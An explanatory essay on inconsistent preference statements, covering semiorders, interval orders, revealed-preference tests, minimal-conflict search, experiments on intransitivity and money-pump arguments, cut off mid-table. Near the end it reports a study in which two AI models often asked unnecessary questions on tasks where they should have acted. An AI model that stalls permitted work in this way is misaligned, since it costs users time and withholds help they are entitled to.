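In a semiorder, the score drops by more than 1 at each strict link of a chain and can rise by at most 1 at each weak link. A closed chain ends at the score it started with, so its rises must make up for its drops. A semiorder therefore allows a closed chain with strict links only if the chain has more weak links than strict ones.

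If every closed chain meets this condition, suitable scores exist. Boyadzhiyska, Isaak and Trenk (2017), in *A Simple Proof Characterizing Interval Orders*, use a well-known theorem that also applies here. It concerns points joined by arrows, each with a number called its weight. We can give the points values so that following any arrow raises the value by at most that arrow's weight exactly when no closed path has a negative total weight.

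For a semiorder, each weak link gets weight 1 and each strict link gets −1 − ε, where ε is a tiny positive number that makes the drop larger than 1. A closed chain with w weak and s strict links has total weight w − s − sε. If w is at least s + 1, the total is at least 1 − sε. Only chains that visit each option at most once need checking, so this total isn't negative as long as ε is no larger than 1 divided by the number of options. The Bellman–Ford shortest-path algorithm either produces the scores or finds a closed chain with negative weight.

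The holiday cycle A ≻ B ≽ C ≽ D ≻ A has two strict and two weak links, so it doesn't fit a semiorder. A result in *Eliciting the Just-Noticeable Difference* (Dziewulski, 2016) also shows this. If the strict comparisons in a chain outnumber the indifferent ones, the first option is noticeably better than the last. The chain D ≻ A ≻ B ≽ C has two strict links and one weak link, so Dubrovnik should be noticeably better than Cork, but the person called them about the same.

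Weakening statement (4) to "Dubrovnik is at least as good as Athens" would be enough. The cycle would then have one strict link and three weak ones, and scores of 1.5 for Athens, 0 for Bergen, 0.5 for Cork and 1 for Dubrovnik would satisfy every link among the four cities. The cycle would still contradict a total preorder.

### Options whose value is vague

A semiorder uses the same margin for every option. But people know some options better than others. Someone who has been to Athens many times may have only a hazy idea of Cork. Peter Fishburn's *interval orders* (1970) allow for this by giving each option a range of values instead of a single score. We can write the range of x as [l(x), h(x)], where l(x) is its lowest value and h(x) is its highest.

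- x ≻ y means l(x) > h(y), so the whole range of x lies above the whole range of y
- x ≽ y means h(x) ≥ l(y), so the range of y does not lie entirely above that of x

An interval order whose ranges all have the same length is a semiorder (*Extended Formulations for Order Polytopes through Network Flows*, 2017).

The test for interval orders depends on whether a closed chain has two weak links in a row. Suppose it doesn't, and that it contains a strict link x ≻ y. If the next link is also strict, y ≻ z, then l(x) > h(y) ≥ l(y). If a weak link y ≽ v comes before the next strict link, then l(x) > h(y) ≥ l(v). In both cases the lowest value, l, falls from the start of one strict link to the start of the next. It would keep falling all the way around the chain, which is impossible because the chain ends where it started.

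An interval order allows a closed chain with strict links only if two weak links occur in a row somewhere in it. In y ≽ v ≽ z, the range of v only has to reach low enough to meet the range of y and high enough to meet that of z, so z can lie far above y if the range of v is wide enough.

To check a whole list, we can adapt the graph that Boyadzhiyska and colleagues use. It has two points for every option x, the low end l(x) and the high end h(x) of its range. An arrow leads from l(x) to h(y) for each strict link x ≻ y, from h(x) to l(y) for each weak link x ≽ y, and from h(x) to l(x) for each option. The value can't rise along any arrow, and it has to fall along the arrows for strict links. Any circle passes through a low end, and every arrow from a low end is strict, so a circle would require a value to be lower than itself. The links fit an interval order exactly when the graph has no circle,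 which a computer can also check in linear time.

The holiday cycle passes, because the weak links B ≽ C and C ≽ D come one after the other. These ranges satisfy all five statements:

| City | Range |
|---|---|
| Edinburgh | [6, 7] |
| Dubrovnik | [4, 5] |
| Athens | [2, 3] |
| Bergen | [0, 1] |
| Cork | [0.5, 4.5] |

Cork's range overlaps those of Bergen, Athens and Dubrovnik, so Cork isn't noticeably better or worse than any of them. The exact numbers can vary, but Cork's range must be wider than Athens's if the ranges are to satisfy the statements. It has to reach down to Bergen's range, which lies entirely below Athens's, and up to Dubrovnik's, which lies entirely above Athens's, so it must contain all of Athens's range.

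This also explains why the semiorder failed. Boyadzhiyska and colleagues cite Scott and Suppes's theorem that an interval order is a semiorder exactly when it doesn't contain three options in a clear order and a fourth that isn't clearly better or worse than any of them. Dubrovnik, Athens and Bergen are in a clear order here, and Cork is the fourth option.

Cork only has to be slightly vaguer than the other cities. If their ranges all have length 1 and the gaps between them are small, a length of 1.2 is enough for Cork. A longer chain of ranked cities would require more vagueness. By a theorem of Fishburn's, which Boyadzhiyska and colleagues prove more simply, an interval order can have all its ranges between 1 and k units long, for a whole number k, unless some option is indistinguishable from k + 2 others that are in a clear order. If the person couldn't tell Cork apart from five clearly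 ranked cities, Cork's range would therefore have to be more than three times as long as the shortest range.

So an unnoticeable difference between Cork and Dubrovnik conflicts with the other statements only if the threshold is the same for every city. If cities can have different thresholds, the statements are consistent, provided we read "Bergen is at least as good as Cork" in statement (2) as meaning only that Cork isn't noticeably better. If the person meant that anything clearly better than Bergen is also clearly better than Cork, then Athens is clearly better than Cork. Dubrovnik is clearly better than Athens, so it is clearly better than Cork too, which contradicts the statement that the difference between them is unnoticeable.

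### Weaker requirements

We can weaken the requirement further by asking only that strict preference be transitive. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls such a relation quasi-transitive. A weak link x ≽ y then means only that y isn't better than x. If the chain contains just one weak link, the strict links lead from y to x, so y is better than x, which contradicts the weak link. With two or more weak links, this contradiction doesn't follow.

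The weakest requirement in common use is that strict preferences alone never form a circle. It allows a circle of three or more statements if even one of them is weak, as in "A is better than B, B is better than C, and C is at least as good as A". However, "A is better than B" still contradicts "B is at least as good as A" by definition.

The table lists the requirements from the strongest to the weakest, with an example of what we gain by moving down one row.

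| Order required | Closed chains it forbids | Forbidden here but allowed in the next row |
|---|---|---|
| Total or partial preorder | Any chain with a strict link | A ≻ C ≽ B ≽ A (the coffee cups in miniature) |
| Semiorder | Any chain with a strict link and no more weak links than strict ones | A ≻ B ≽ C ≽ D ≻ A (the holiday cities) |
| Interval order | Any chain with a strict link and no two weak links in a row | A ≻ B ≽ D ≻ C ≽ A |
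| Transitive strict preference | Any chain with a strict link and at most one weak link | A ≻ B ≻ C ≽ A |
| No circle of strict preferences | Any chain of strict links only, and any pair x ≻ y, y ≽ x | |

The chain in the interval-order row has as many strict and weak links as the holiday cycle, but they alternate. The person would be saying that Athens is clearly better than Bergen and Dubrovnik is clearly better than Cork, but that Dubrovnik isn't noticeably better than Bergen and Athens isn't noticeably better than Cork. Making one city vague can't reconcile these statements, because no city lies between two weak links.

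If every link is strict, all five requirements are equivalent, because each forbids only circles of strict links. *On hybrid order dimension* (2020) proves that a relation extends to a semiorder if and only if it has no circle. Someone who says that A is better than B, B than C, and C than A therefore cannot make these statements consistent by appealing to small differences or vague values.

### The same test applied to shopping

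Economists apply the strict-cycle test to purchases. Suppose a shopper chooses one basket of goods when another would have cost the same or less. The chosen basket is *revealed preferred* to the other, which gives a weak link. If the other basket was strictly cheaper, the link is strict, because the shopper could have bought it and had money left for more of everything. The *generalized axiom of revealed preference*, or GARP, forbids closed chains of these links that include a strict one. *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles* (Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah, 2024) surveys the many results based on it.

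*A comprehensive revealed preference approach to approximate utility maximisation* (Dziewulski, 2022) gives an example, scaled up here to whole pieces of fruit. On Monday apples cost 1 euro and pears 2 euros, and a shopper buys three pears for 6 euros. Two apples and two pears would have cost the same, so the three pears are at least as good as the mixed basket. On Tuesday apples cost 2 euros and pears 1 euro. The shopper buys the mixed basket for 6 euros, although three pears would have cost only 3 euros, so the mixed basket is better than the three pears. Together, the two comparisons form a strict cycle.

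By Afriat's theorem (1967), a finite set of purchases satisfies GARP exactly when the shopper could have been choosing the affordable basket with the highest score each time, using scores that rise with quantities. Without the condition on quantities, we could explain any purchases by giving all baskets the same score, just as a tie among all the options satisfies any list of weak links.

A simpler condition, the weak axiom of revealed preference, rules out only contradictions between pairs of baskets. According to *Ever since Ellsberg* (2026), the two axioms are equivalent when there are two goods. With more goods, purchases can pass every pairwise check and still form a longer cycle, as the holiday statements do.

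Dziewulski (2016) examined the grocery purchases of 494 households and found that 396 violated GARP. He then calculated the smallest margin that would make each household's purchases fit a semiorder, where the margin is the percentage by which a basket has to grow before the household notices the improvement. The median margin among the 396 was about 7%, which suggests that most of the violations were small. Any set of purchases fits a semiorder if the margin is large enough, so a fit isn't informative by itself.

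Widening the margin works for purchases because it turns strict links into weak ones. But when people state a strict preference aloud, we can't turn it into a weak one without changing what they said. No margin makes the holiday statements fit a semiorder, because their cycle has too few weak links.

Dziewulski's 2022 paper goes further and uses only the strict comparisons. If these form no circle, some set of scores explains the purchases, assuming the shopper sometimes overlooks a better basket. The fruit shopper passes because only Tuesday's link is strict. This test is sensible for purchases, where a weak link may mean only that the shopper picked one basket without much thought. It is too lenient for statements, because it would accept "A is at least as good as B" together with "B is better than A", which contradict each other.

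### Which order to require

A total preorder is the most useful requirement for a system that has to choose from lists that change. It prevents the odd choices that appear when ties aren't transitive, and if the person has made only positive comparisons, it rules out no statements that a partial preorder would allow. If the person has said that two options can't be compared, a partial preorder is better, because a total one would rule out a claim that may be true.

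Semiorders and interval orders are more useful as a second test, after the first has found a contradiction. If the statements fit a semiorder, small unnoticed differences could explain the contradiction. If they fit only an interval order, at least one option must be vaguer than another, and the closed chain shows which options to check. Fitting a weaker order doesn't prove either explanation, since the person may know Cork well and have changed their mind about Athens.

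Accepting the weaker order also allows the odd choices again. Under the ranges above, adding Athens to a list of Bergen and Cork again rules out Bergen but not Cork. There is now a reason for this, because Athens is clearly better than Bergen, while Cork might turn out to be better than Athens.

### Finding a minimal conflict

A report that "the statements are contradictory" isn't much help to someone who has made fifty of them. It is more useful to show a *minimal conflict*, a set of statements that can't all hold but can once any one of them is removed. The simplest way to find one is by deletion:

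1. Start with all the statements.
2. Leave out one statement and test the rest.
3. If the rest are still contradictory, discard the statement for good. If they are consistent, put it back.
4. Do the same for each of the other statements in turn.

In the holiday example, leaving out statement (1) makes the rest consistent, so we put it back. The same is true of (2), (3) and (4). Leaving out (5) doesn't remove the contradiction, so we discard (5). The minimal conflict is statements (1) to (4), and the person doesn't need to reconsider Edinburgh.

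The result is always minimal. We kept each statement because the others were consistent without it, and a consistent set stays consistent when we discard more statements later. The method works for every order in the table, as long as we use the right test in step 2.

Deletion needs one test per statement, which can take a long time if each test is slow. QuickXplain, published by Ulrich Junker in 2004, usually needs far fewer tests when the conflict is small. It splits the statements into two halves and takes the first half as given. If that half is contradictory, it discards the second half after a single test. Otherwise it searches the second half, again by splitting, for the statements needed to complete a contradiction. It then takes those as given and searches the first half in the same way. To find a conflict of four statements among 1,000, it needs at most about 72 tests, compared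 with 1,000 for deletion.

For total preorders, we can find a conflict more quickly by following the arrows. We take a strict arrow x ≻ y inside a group and find the shortest path from y back to x, which completes a cycle. If each arrow in the cycle comes from a different statement, and each of those statements gives only one arrow, the statements form a minimal conflict, because removing any of them breaks the cycle.

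This can fail when one statement gives several links. Suppose someone says "Edinburgh beats all of them", "Athens is at least as good as Bergen" and "Bergen is at least as good as Edinburgh". If we start from the strict link E ≻ A, we find the cycle E ≻ A ≽ B ≽ E, which uses all three statements. But the second is unnecessary, because "all of them" includes Bergen and so the first and third contradict each other on their own. Running the deletion method on the statements in the cycle removes the second, and it is quick because the cycle uses so few statements.

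A set of statements may also contain more than one minimal conflict. If the holidaymaker added "Cork is better than Athens" as statement (6), then statements (1), (2) and (6) would form the cycle A ≻ B ≽ C ≻ A. Withdrawing statement (4) would resolve the original conflict among (1) to (4) but not this new one. Deletion finds only one of these conflicts, and which one depends on the order in which we go through the statements.

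Listing every minimal conflict can take far longer than finding one. Suppose ten strict preferences form a circle, and the person has expressed each one twice in different words. Choosing one wording for each preference gives a minimal conflict, so the 20 statements contain 2¹⁰ = 1,024 minimal conflicts. A program should therefore merge statements that give the same links before it looks for conflicts, but keep a record of every statement that gave each link.

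## Working out why the statements clash

A minimal conflict shows which statements to look at, but not why the person made them. Once we have ruled out a translator's error, there are at least six possible causes, and most have a recognisable sign.

| Cause | How it might arise in the holiday example | Sign |
|---|---|---|
| Slip | The person meant to put Athens above Dubrovnik | The answer changes when someone asks again soon afterwards |
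| Change of mind | The person read about a heatwave in Athens before making statement (4) | Answers agree within one conversation but differ between conversations |
| Different criteria | The person compares Athens and Bergen on weather, but Dubrovnik and Athens on price | The reasons differ from one comparison to the next |
| Different descriptions | "Athens" means a seaside hotel in statement (1) and a hostel in statement (4) | The circle disappears when every comparison uses the same full descriptions |
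| Many small steps | Each city on a long list is slightly cheaper and slightly duller than the one before | Every difference is small except the one that closes the circle |
| Considered view | The person thinks each comparison is right as it stands | The circle survives all of these checks |

### Slips and changes of mind

Birnbaum (2021), in *Testing Transitivity of Preference in Individuals*, asks each question twice in a short session to estimate how often people answer wrongly. If a person gives the wrong answer with probability e, independently each time, their two answers to a question differ with probability 2e(1 − e), because either answer can be the wrong one. So someone who answers wrongly 10% of the time gives two different answers to 18% of the questions.

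Slips at this rate can produce a circle. Suppose a person firmly ranks three cities x ≻ y ≻ z and answers all three questions about them. The answers form a circle if the person slips only on x versus z (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 8.1%), or slips on both other questions but answers x versus z correctly (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.9%), for a total of 9%. If all three questions have the same slip rate e, the chance of a circle is e(1 − e), half the rate of reversals. When a circle came from slips, repeating the three questions produces the same circle only about 7% of the time.

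Birnbaum's method assumes that people may change their minds between sessions but not within one. So someone who has changed their mind gives matching answers within each session, apart from slips, but different answers in different sessions. Recording when the person made each statement helps, since statements (1) to (3) might describe last month's preferences and statement (4) today's.

People may also remember their first answer and repeat it just to be consistent. The second question should therefore come later, among other questions and with the cities in the opposite order.

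### Why circular choices don't prove a circular preference

Even a steady pattern of circular choices can come from preferences that are never circular. *Transitivity of Preferences* (Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober, 2011) gives the example of a student who meets his adviser three times a week and always offers her a choice of two places. She picks the alumni center over the library, the library over the coffee shop, and the coffee shop over the alumni center, each two thirds of the time.

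The adviser simply picks the place closer to where she is teaching that day, which gives her a different ranking on each day:

| Day | Closest | Second | Furthest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | alumni center | library | coffee shop |
| Wednesday | library | coffee shop | alumni center |
| Friday | coffee shop | alumni center | library |

Each ranking is transitive, and each of the student's three majority choices matches two of the rankings. The choices form a circle only because she left out the day. When someone's statements form a circle, it therefore helps to ask whether they had the same circumstances in mind each time.

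Many researchers have counted an option as preferred if a person chooses it at least half the time, and have then checked whether these majority preferences are transitive. This requirement, *weak stochastic transitivity*, would wrongly class the adviser as circular. Regenwetter and colleagues instead require the shares of the choices "A over B", "B over C" and "C over A" to add up to at most 2. A transitive ranking can agree with at most two of these three choices, so a person who always chooses by some transitive ranking, even a different one each time, will meet this requirement. The adviser's shares meet it because they add up to exactly 2. Shares of 90%, 90% and 30% add up to 2.1, so no mixture of transitive rankings can produce them.

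This requirement is called the *triangle inequality*, and Birnbaum shows that it can fail when a person's preferences are consistent and hold when they are often circular. A person with the fixed ranking X ≻ Y ≻ Z who slips 10% of the time on the first two comparisons and 30% of the time on the third also produces shares of 90%, 90% and 30%. Another person's preferences might form the circle X ≻ Y ≻ Z ≻ X a third of the time, the opposite circle a third of the time, and the ranking X ≻ Y ≻ Z the rest of the time. This person chooses X over Y and Y over Z two thirds of the time and Z over X one third of the time. These shares meet both requirements, although the preferences are circular two thirds of the time. To detect the circles, we need to know which answers the person gave together and whether they gave the same combination again.

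### How often preferences are circular

Kenneth May (1954) had 62 students compare three hypothetical marriage partners, two at a time. The first was very intelligent, plain and well off; the second was intelligent, very good-looking and poor; and the third was fairly intelligent, good-looking and rich. Seventeen students preferred the first to the second, the second to the third, and the third to the first. Nobody had the reverse circle of preferences. Each partner in the students' circle is better than the next on two of the three qualities, so anyone who always picks the partner who is better on more qualities will choose in a circle.

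But the students made each comparison only once, so we can't tell from May's results whether the circles were steady preferences or slips. The fact that all 17 circles ran the same way doesn't settle this, because slips can also make one direction more common, as Birnbaum points out.

Amos Tversky (1969) had people choose repeatedly between pairs of gambles drawn from a set of five. From each gamble to the next, the chance of winning rose by 1/24, from 7/24 to 11/24, while the prize fell by 25 cents, from $5.00 to $4.00. Of 18 students, Tversky selected eight who had mostly chosen the bigger prize between neighbouring gambles but the better chance between the two extremes. Over five weekly sessions, these eight chose between each pair 20 times. Tversky concluded that five of them violated weak stochastic transitivity. *Violations of transitive preference* (Ranyard, Montgomery and colleagues,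 2024) describes the design in detail.

Later researchers have disagreed about the statistics. Iverson and Falmagne (1985) found an error in Tversky's test and, after correcting it, counted only one significant violation. Ranyard and colleagues used more accurate methods and counted three. Regenwetter and colleagues tested the triangle inequality instead and found one clear violation.

Regenwetter and colleagues also repeated the experiment with 18 students they had not selected in advance. Each student chose 20 times between every pair in three sets of gambles, which gave 54 sets of results. Only two of these significantly violated the triangle inequality, which could be due to chance, and both came from the same student. In a simulation, the test detected about 77% of randomly generated violations, so it could have missed some. It can also miss people who switch between opposite circles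 of preference.

The same researchers reanalysed 107 data sets, including May's, that pooled many people's choices, and found only four significant violations. But pooling makes circular choices hard to detect. Someone with circular choices adds 3 to the sum in the triangle inequality, while someone with a transitive ranking adds 1 or 2, so the average can stay below 2 even when a sizeable minority make circular choices.

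Other evidence points to more violations. Ranyard and colleagues report that analyses of four later experiments with gambles like Tversky's gave strong evidence against the triangle inequality for about a quarter of the participants. These participants probably weren't just switching between rankings, but they could still have made slips more often on some questions than on others.

Birnbaum's own experiment allows for both slips and changes of mind. In one set of gambles, each gamble had three equally likely prizes:

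| Gamble | Prizes | Compared with the next gamble |
|---|---|---|
| X | $15, $15, $3 | pays more than Y with probability 2/3 |
| Y | $10, $10, $10 | pays more than Z with probability 2/3 |
| Z | $27, $5, $5 | pays more than X with probability 5/9 |

Anyone who always picks the gamble more likely to pay more will therefore choose in a circle. Students worked through 30 short sessions within two hours, and each session included every choice twice. Of the 22 students whose answers were careful enough to analyse, seven had significantly circular preferences at least part of the time, and fourteen showed signs of changing their preferences during the experiment. Birnbaum estimates that one student's preferences were circular 95% of the time. Another student mostly gave transitive answers for 21 sessions and then switched to the circular pattern. For 20 of the 22, the most common pattern was a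 transitive ranking.

In *Identifying Nontransitive Preferences*, Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Garagnani (2023) use response times to separate preferences from noise. People usually decide faster when their preference is stronger, so slow choices are more likely to be mistakes. The researchers conclude that someone prefers x to y only if, for every time limit, the person chose x within that limit at least as often as y.

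This rule would not class the adviser's preferences as circular. She chooses the library over the alumni center only on Wednesdays, when the library is the closest place and the alumni center the furthest, so she should decide quickly. On the other two days she chooses the alumni center, but the two places are next to each other in her ranking, so she should take longer. If so, she picks the library more often in her fastest choices but the alumni center more often overall, and the rule infers no preference between them.

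Alós-Ferrer and colleagues applied the rule to two earlier experiments, in which 60 and 30 people chose repeatedly between lotteries. They considered every loop of three or more lotteries for which the rule gave a preference at each step. On average, the preferences were circular in 19% of these loops in one experiment and 14% in the other. The researchers conclude that no model combining transitive preferences with noise can explain these circular preferences. This conclusion depends on response times reflecting only how strong a preference is. If people choose one kind of lottery faster out of habit, for instance, the rule could give the wrong preference.

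These figures don't apply directly to everyday statements. The experimenters chose gambles that were likely to produce circles, and they counted different things, such as people in one study and loops in another. But the figures suggest that some people's preferences really are circular, so we shouldn't assume every circle is a mistake.

### Criteria, descriptions and small steps

One of Tversky's explanations was a rule of thumb called the *lexicographic semiorder*. A person first compares the chances of winning and picks the better chance if the difference exceeds some threshold. Otherwise the person picks the bigger prize. Suppose the threshold is 2/24. The person then prefers a gamble with a 7/24 chance to one with an 8/24 chance, because the chances are close and the 7/24 gamble has the bigger prize. The person prefers the 8/24 gamble to a 10/24 gamble for the same reason. But 10/24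 exceeds 7/24 by more than the threshold, so the person prefers the 10/24 gamble to the 7/24 gamble.

People may be less likely to choose in circles if they judge each option as a whole. In three experiments, *Within-alternative processing supports transitivity of preferences in multiattribute choice* (2026) found some real violations of transitivity, but choices were transitive much more often when the display made it easier to combine each option's features. We could therefore ask the person to rate each holiday city by itself before comparing any of them. If the ratings agree with every statement but one, the person may have used a different criterion for that comparison. But the ratings shouldn't replace the statements, because any set of scores would hide a circle that the person really meant.

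Incomplete descriptions can also change which feature people use to compare options. Suppose one hotel's listing gives its price and breakfast, another's its breakfast and room size, and a third's its room size and price. Each pair of listings has only one feature in common, so a traveller may compare the first two hotels on breakfast, the second and third on room size, and the third and first on price. The traveller can easily end up preferring the first to the second, the second to the third, and the third to the first. This cycle may disappear once all three listings are complete.

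Changing only the layout of a description can reverse a preference. Birnbaum, Navarro-Martinez and colleagues (2016), in *Risky decision making*, discuss these two gambles:

| Gamble | Prizes |
|---|---|
| Better | $96 with a 90% chance, $14 with 5%, $12 with 5% |
| Worse | $96 with an 85% chance, $90 with 5%, $12 with 10% |

If we line up the prizes from highest to lowest, the better gamble always pays at least as much. Yet in an earlier study with gambles like these, about 70% of undergraduates chose the worse one. When researchers split both gambles into matching rows, so that the $96 in one stood opposite the $90 in the other, only about 10% did. Birnbaum and colleagues tested whether such reversals also lead to circular preferences, which could happen if people recognise the better gamble in simple comparisons but miss it in complicated ones. After allowing for slips, they found very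 few participants, if any, whose preferences were truly circular.

The most common circles that Alós-Ferrer and colleagues found came from small steps. People repeatedly accepted a slightly smaller prize for a slightly better chance of winning, then gave up a lot of that chance for a much bigger prize, which took them back to where they had started. We can check for this in a long list of statements by asking about options that are several steps apart. If the answers start to contradict the chain after a few steps, the person may be giving too little weight to each small loss.

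### The money pump

If a circle survives these checks, the person may simply prefer things that way. Philosophers disagree about whether that can be rational. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, defends the main argument that it can't, and begins with an academic in 1955 who could have any of three contracts:

| Contract | Post | Salary |
|---|---|---|
| A | full professor | $5,000 |
| B | associate professor | $5,500 |
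| C | assistant professor | $6,000 |

The academic prefers A to B and B to C, because in each pair the first post is more prestigious and pays only slightly less. But they prefer C to A, because C pays a lot more. They have contract A, so the dean can exploit them as the dealer exploited the stamp collector. The academic pays $20 each time to swap A for C, C for B and B for A, and ends up with contract A again and $60 less.

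An academic who knows the dean's plan can avoid this by reasoning backwards. At the last step they would pay to swap B for A, so taking B at the second step would leave them with A and less money. They prefer C to that, so they make the first swap and then stop. They have paid $20, but for a contract they prefer to the original.

But foresight doesn't protect against every money pump. *Money Pump with Foresight* (Rabinowicz, 2000) showed that a persistent exploiter can still succeed, and *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight* (Gustafsson and Rabinowicz, 2020) simplified the argument. In the version Gustafsson relies on, the dean announces three offers in advance, and accepting any of them ends the series.

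1. Pay $20 and keep A.
2. If the academic refuses, swap A for B free of charge.
3. If the academic refuses again, swap A for C free of charge.

The academic would take C at the third offer because they prefer it to A. The second offer is therefore a choice between B and C, and they would take B. That makes the first offer a choice between B and paying $20 to keep A. If they prefer A to B by more than $20, they pay. But they could have kept A for free by refusing all three offers.

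Critics reply that being open to exploitation isn't the same as being irrational, since few people ever meet such a dean. Gustafsson answers that whether someone is rational shouldn't depend on which situations they happen to face, so one possible case of exploitation is enough to show irrationality, however unlikely or harmless it is. He also accepts that paying the $20 is sensible given the academic's preferences, so he blames the preferences. Someone who thinks that rational preferences can serve a person badly in unusual situations can reject this step.

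Another reply is that the academic could decide in advance to refuse every offer and stick to that plan. They would then have to keep A at the third offer, even though they prefer C and only those two contracts are left. Gustafsson assumes that a rational choice depends only on the options still open, which rules out keeping A because of the plan. Whether the pump works depends on whether having made a plan can be a reason to follow it.

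The holiday circle A ≻ B ≽ C ∼ D ≻ A contains a weak preference and a tie, so the person might refuse to swap at those points. Gustafsson closes this gap by making some options slightly worse. Suppose a difference of 1 euro is enough to break a tie, and the person would pay more than 2 euros to have Dubrovnik instead of Athens. Then every preference in this circle is strict:

- Athens is better than Bergen.
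- Bergen is better than Cork at an extra cost of 1 euro.
- Cork at an extra 1 euro is better than Dubrovnik at an extra 2 euros.
- Dubrovnik at an extra 2 euros is better than Athens.

This doesn't work if "about the same" meant that the person was undecided, because 1 euro probably wouldn't settle the matter.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Donald Davidson objected to circular preferences for a different reason. We would not know what "longer than" meant if it weren't transitive, and Davidson thought the same was true of "preferred to". But we can easily understand the academic's three preferences and the reasons for them, which suggests that a few circular preferences don't make the phrase meaningless.

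Veit (2024) argues in *What to make of intransitive preferences?* that whether to assume transitivity depends on what a model is for, and rejects the idea that a single true theory of rationality could settle the question. A booking system that has to choose from any list of options needs an order, but a description of someone's tastes can include a cycle.

### Circles that people defend

Warren Quinn's *self-torturer* (1990) is a well-known example of circular preferences that each seem reasonable. A device in a person's body has settings from 0 to 1,000, and each increase adds a negligible amount of pain. Once a week the person may move up one setting and receive $10,000, but they can never go back. Each step seems worth taking, but after all 1,000 they would have $10 million and be in so much pain that they would gladly give up the money to return to 0.

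If the person's ranking were transitive, they would have to prefer staying at at least one setting to moving up to the next, even though they can hardly feel the increase. Quinn's advice was to choose a reasonable stopping point in advance and keep to it. The same approach can be used to resist the money pump, but in both cases the person has to refuse a step they would prefer to take when they reach the stopping point.

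Larry Temkin, in *A Continuum Argument for Intransitivity* (1996), and Stuart Rachels, in *Counterexamples to the Transitivity of Better Than* (1998), argue that "better than" itself isn't transitive. Their arguments concern what is really better, so they would apply even to someone who judged every case correctly. One kind of case starts with two years of torture. A slightly milder pain that lasts several times as long seems worse. Repeating this change enough times leads to a mild discomfort that lasts for an enormous time. Each step seems to make things worse, yet many people think the long, mild discomfort is better than the two years of torture.

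Temkin explains this by suggesting that what matters in a comparison depends on the options we compare. When two pains are almost equally intense, the longer one is worse. When one is torture and the other a mild discomfort, intensity matters far more than duration. If that is right, using different criteria in different comparisons isn't always a mistake.

Defenders of transitivity have to reject one of the steps or the final comparison. They can reasonably distrust our intuitions about pains lasting thousands of years, which nobody has experienced. But the steps seem hard to deny, especially the early ones, where the periods are short enough to imagine. Everyday choices rarely involve such extreme differences, so these cases give little reason to think that a circle of preferences among four holiday cities is correct.

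### When the alternatives change an option

Some circles disappear when we describe the options more precisely. John Broome discussed such an example in *Weighing Goods* (1991), and Gustafsson uses a version of it. A man prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, and visiting Rome to going mountaineering. But he prefers mountaineering to staying at home, because staying at home when he could have gone mountaineering would be cowardly.

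If staying at home is a single option, his preferences form a circle. But he may see it as two options, "home when the alternative was Rome" and "home when the alternative was mountaineering". His preferences then fit a single ranking:

home (instead of Rome) ≻ Rome ≻ mountaineering ≻ home (instead of mountaineering)

We could remove any circle of pairwise choices by counting each option as a different one in each comparison. Suppose someone chooses Athens over Bergen, Bergen over Cork, and Cork over Athens. Counted this way, the three cities become six options, each appearing in only one comparison. No two comparisons would link up into a chain, so transitivity would rule out nothing, whatever the person chose.

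Broome therefore proposed that we treat two outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. The man can reasonably care about being a coward, so the two ways of staying at home are different options. If the only difference were that the other ticket had been to Rome, they would be the same option. Gustafsson similarly treats two outcomes as the same exactly when rationality requires the person to be indifferent between them.

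Gustafsson also uses this limit to defend the money pump. He argues that a rational person must be indifferent between "A with $20 less" and "A with $20 less when I could have kept A for nothing", so they count as the same option and distinguishing them doesn't avoid the circle. The limit makes transitivity meaningful again, but we must first decide which differences a person may rationally care about. People who disagree about that will also disagree about which preferences are circular.

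In the holiday example, the person might explain that Dubrovnik offers the same sun and beaches as Athens for half the price, so going to Athens instead would feel like a waste of money. Athens is then two options, and the statements about the four cities fit this ranking:

Athens (Dubrovnik not available) ≻ Bergen ≽ Cork ∼ Dubrovnik ≻ Athens (Dubrovnik available)

If Edinburgh sells out, a booking system should offer Bergen if Dubrovnik is still available, and Athens if Dubrovnik has sold out too. It's debatable whether to accept this distinction, because the trip to Athens costs the same in both cases. We can ask the person what would be different about the trip itself. The answer "I'd keep thinking about the money" describes something they could reasonably care about, but "Dubrovnik was on the list" doesn't.

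## Asking the person to resolve a contradiction

The person who made the statements is the best source for correcting them. But every question takes their time, and some contradictions don't affect the choice they face. So we first have to decide whether to ask.

### When to ask

Li, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Ask, Relax, or Act?*, propose a rule for an assistant that knows only some of a person's preferences. A *completion* is a full ranking that agrees with everything the person has said. The assistant should take an action that is acceptable under every completion, if one exists. If none exists but each completion has acceptable actions, the assistant should ask about the missing preference.

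Let Comp(P) be the completions of the stated preferences P, and let Γ(p) be the set of acceptable actions under completion p. The assistant acts if at least one action is in Γ(p) for every p in Comp(P). Suppose a group looking for an apartment hasn't said which of two flats it prefers. If a third flat is better than both, the assistant can go ahead without asking, because the answer wouldn't make a difference. The rule also covers requests that nothing can satisfy, for example when no flat is both cheap enough and close enough to work. More information about preferences wouldn't help, so the assistant should propose the change to the requirements that the group would mind least.

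Li and colleagues tested models on 4,320 tasks about allocating objects, scheduling meetings, choosing apartments and matching two groups of people. The tasks came in pairs, with one task where the assistant should act and one where it should ask a question or propose a change. For a third of the tasks, the researchers hid one comparison between neighbouring items in a ranking, so the ranking could be completed in two ways. The rest concerned unclear objectives or impossible requirements.

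GPT-6 Astra and Claude Sonnet 5 were both much better at noticing that something was missing than at recognizing when it didn't matter. GPT-6 Astra made the right decision in 92.57% of the tasks, but 303 of its 321 errors came in the half of the tasks where it should have acted. It was wrong in about 14% of those, compared with less than 1% of the tasks that called for a question or a change. Claude Sonnet 5 had a similar pattern, with 468 of its 551 errors in tasks where it should have acted.

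Clearer instructions raised Astra's accuracy from 92.59% to 97.59% on half of the tasks. For these tasks, the researchers also specified exactly what an answer had to contain and asked for evidence, such as the best action under each completion. A program that handles everyday preferences can use a solver to find the best options under each completion before it decides whether to ask the person.

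The preferences in these tasks are incomplete but not contradictory. The holiday statements contradict each other, so no ranking satisfies them all and they have no completions. Taken literally, the rule would let the assistant book any city, because no completion exists in which that city is unacceptable.

A natural extension, which Li and colleagues did not test, is for the assistant to act if one option is acceptable under every minimal repair, and to ask the person otherwise. Here a minimal repair withdraws just enough statements to make the rest consistent. The holiday statements have four minimal repairs, because withdrawing any one of statements (1) to (4) removes the contradiction.

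| Statement withdrawn | Ranking of the other four cities | Best city with Edinburgh available | Best city without Edinburgh |
|---|---|---|---|
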